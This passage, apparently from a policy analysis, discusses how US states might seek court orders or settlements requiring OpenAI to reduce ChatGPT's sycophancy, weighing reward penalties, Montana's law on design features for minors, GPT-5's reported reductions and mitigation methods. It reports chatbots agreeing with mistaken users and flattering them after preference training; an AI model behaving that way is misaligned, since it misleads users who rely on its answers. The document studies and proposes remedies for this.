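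The requirement to accept valid corrections would keep OpenAI from complying by making ChatGPT stubborn. In the earlier example of preference training, a chatbot came to agree with a mistaken user 41% of the time. If engineers subtracted 0.4 from the reward of every answer that agrees with the user, that figure would fall to about 8%. But suppose the same chatbot agreed with a correct user 80% of the time before preference training, and raters slightly prefer agreement here too. Ordinary training would raise that figure to about 92%, while training with the penalty would lower it to about 60%, so the chatbot would contradict two out of five users who were right.

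A new model could also make an order out of date. Levy (2026) notes in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to ‘cyberhacking agents’* that all the states' allegations may predate the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI could argue that a judge shouldn't regulate a product the company no longer sells. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media found that some of the protections for teenagers don't work as intended. But those protections aren't mainly about sycophancy, so a state seeking this order would need to run its own sycophancy tests on the current app.

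Montana may have a narrower option for children. Its privacy law, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it, requires consent before a company uses a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use of a service. Under that law, a court could order OpenAI to get consent for such features or turn them off, without defining sycophancy. Montana would still have to prove that ChatGPT's agreeableness is a design feature and that it keeps minors using the service longer, which no published experiment has shown.

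### What the known methods can achieve

OpenAI has already shown that it can cut sycophancy substantially. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, it reported that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, based on early measurements of ordinary use. An outside audit by Kirgis and colleagues found a drop of only about half. A court could reasonably expect OpenAI to achieve a similar reduction in a model as sycophantic as GPT-4o, though a newer model may have less room to improve.

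OpenAI acknowledged when it launched GPT-5 that reducing sycophancy can lower users' satisfaction. A court order would bind OpenAI but not its rivals, so users who wanted a more agreeable chatbot could switch to a competitor's. That risk is a fair argument for rules that cover every company, but it is a weak reason to let OpenAI leave a known fault undisclosed.

Other methods could be more precise, though none is ready to go straight into an injunction.

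- Shapira and colleagues' reward penalty applies only to false beliefs, so it should avoid the stubbornness in the example above. But OpenAI would need a way to tell who is right, which is feasible in arithmetic but often impossible in a lovers' quarrel.
- If engineers can adjust agreement and praise separately, as Vennemeyer and others found, an order could target agreement with false statements and leave ChatGPT free to be encouraging.
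- When a user asks for a judgment and not for something personal, leaving the stored profile out of the prompt might avoid the extra agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. The cost is that users would have to repeat relevant details, such as an allergy.
- ChatGPT could check a disputed answer again before changing it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions. Each check takes extra time and computing power, and it helps less where there is no sum to redo.

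A judge who didn't want to choose among these methods could order a result and let OpenAI decide how to achieve it. OpenAI could also settle, as Meta did, and accept terms that a court might hesitate to impose if the company objected on free speech grounds. The easiest term for OpenAI to accept might be the launch testing it promised after the April 2025 update. A settlement could make that promise binding and require OpenAI to give the test results to the states.
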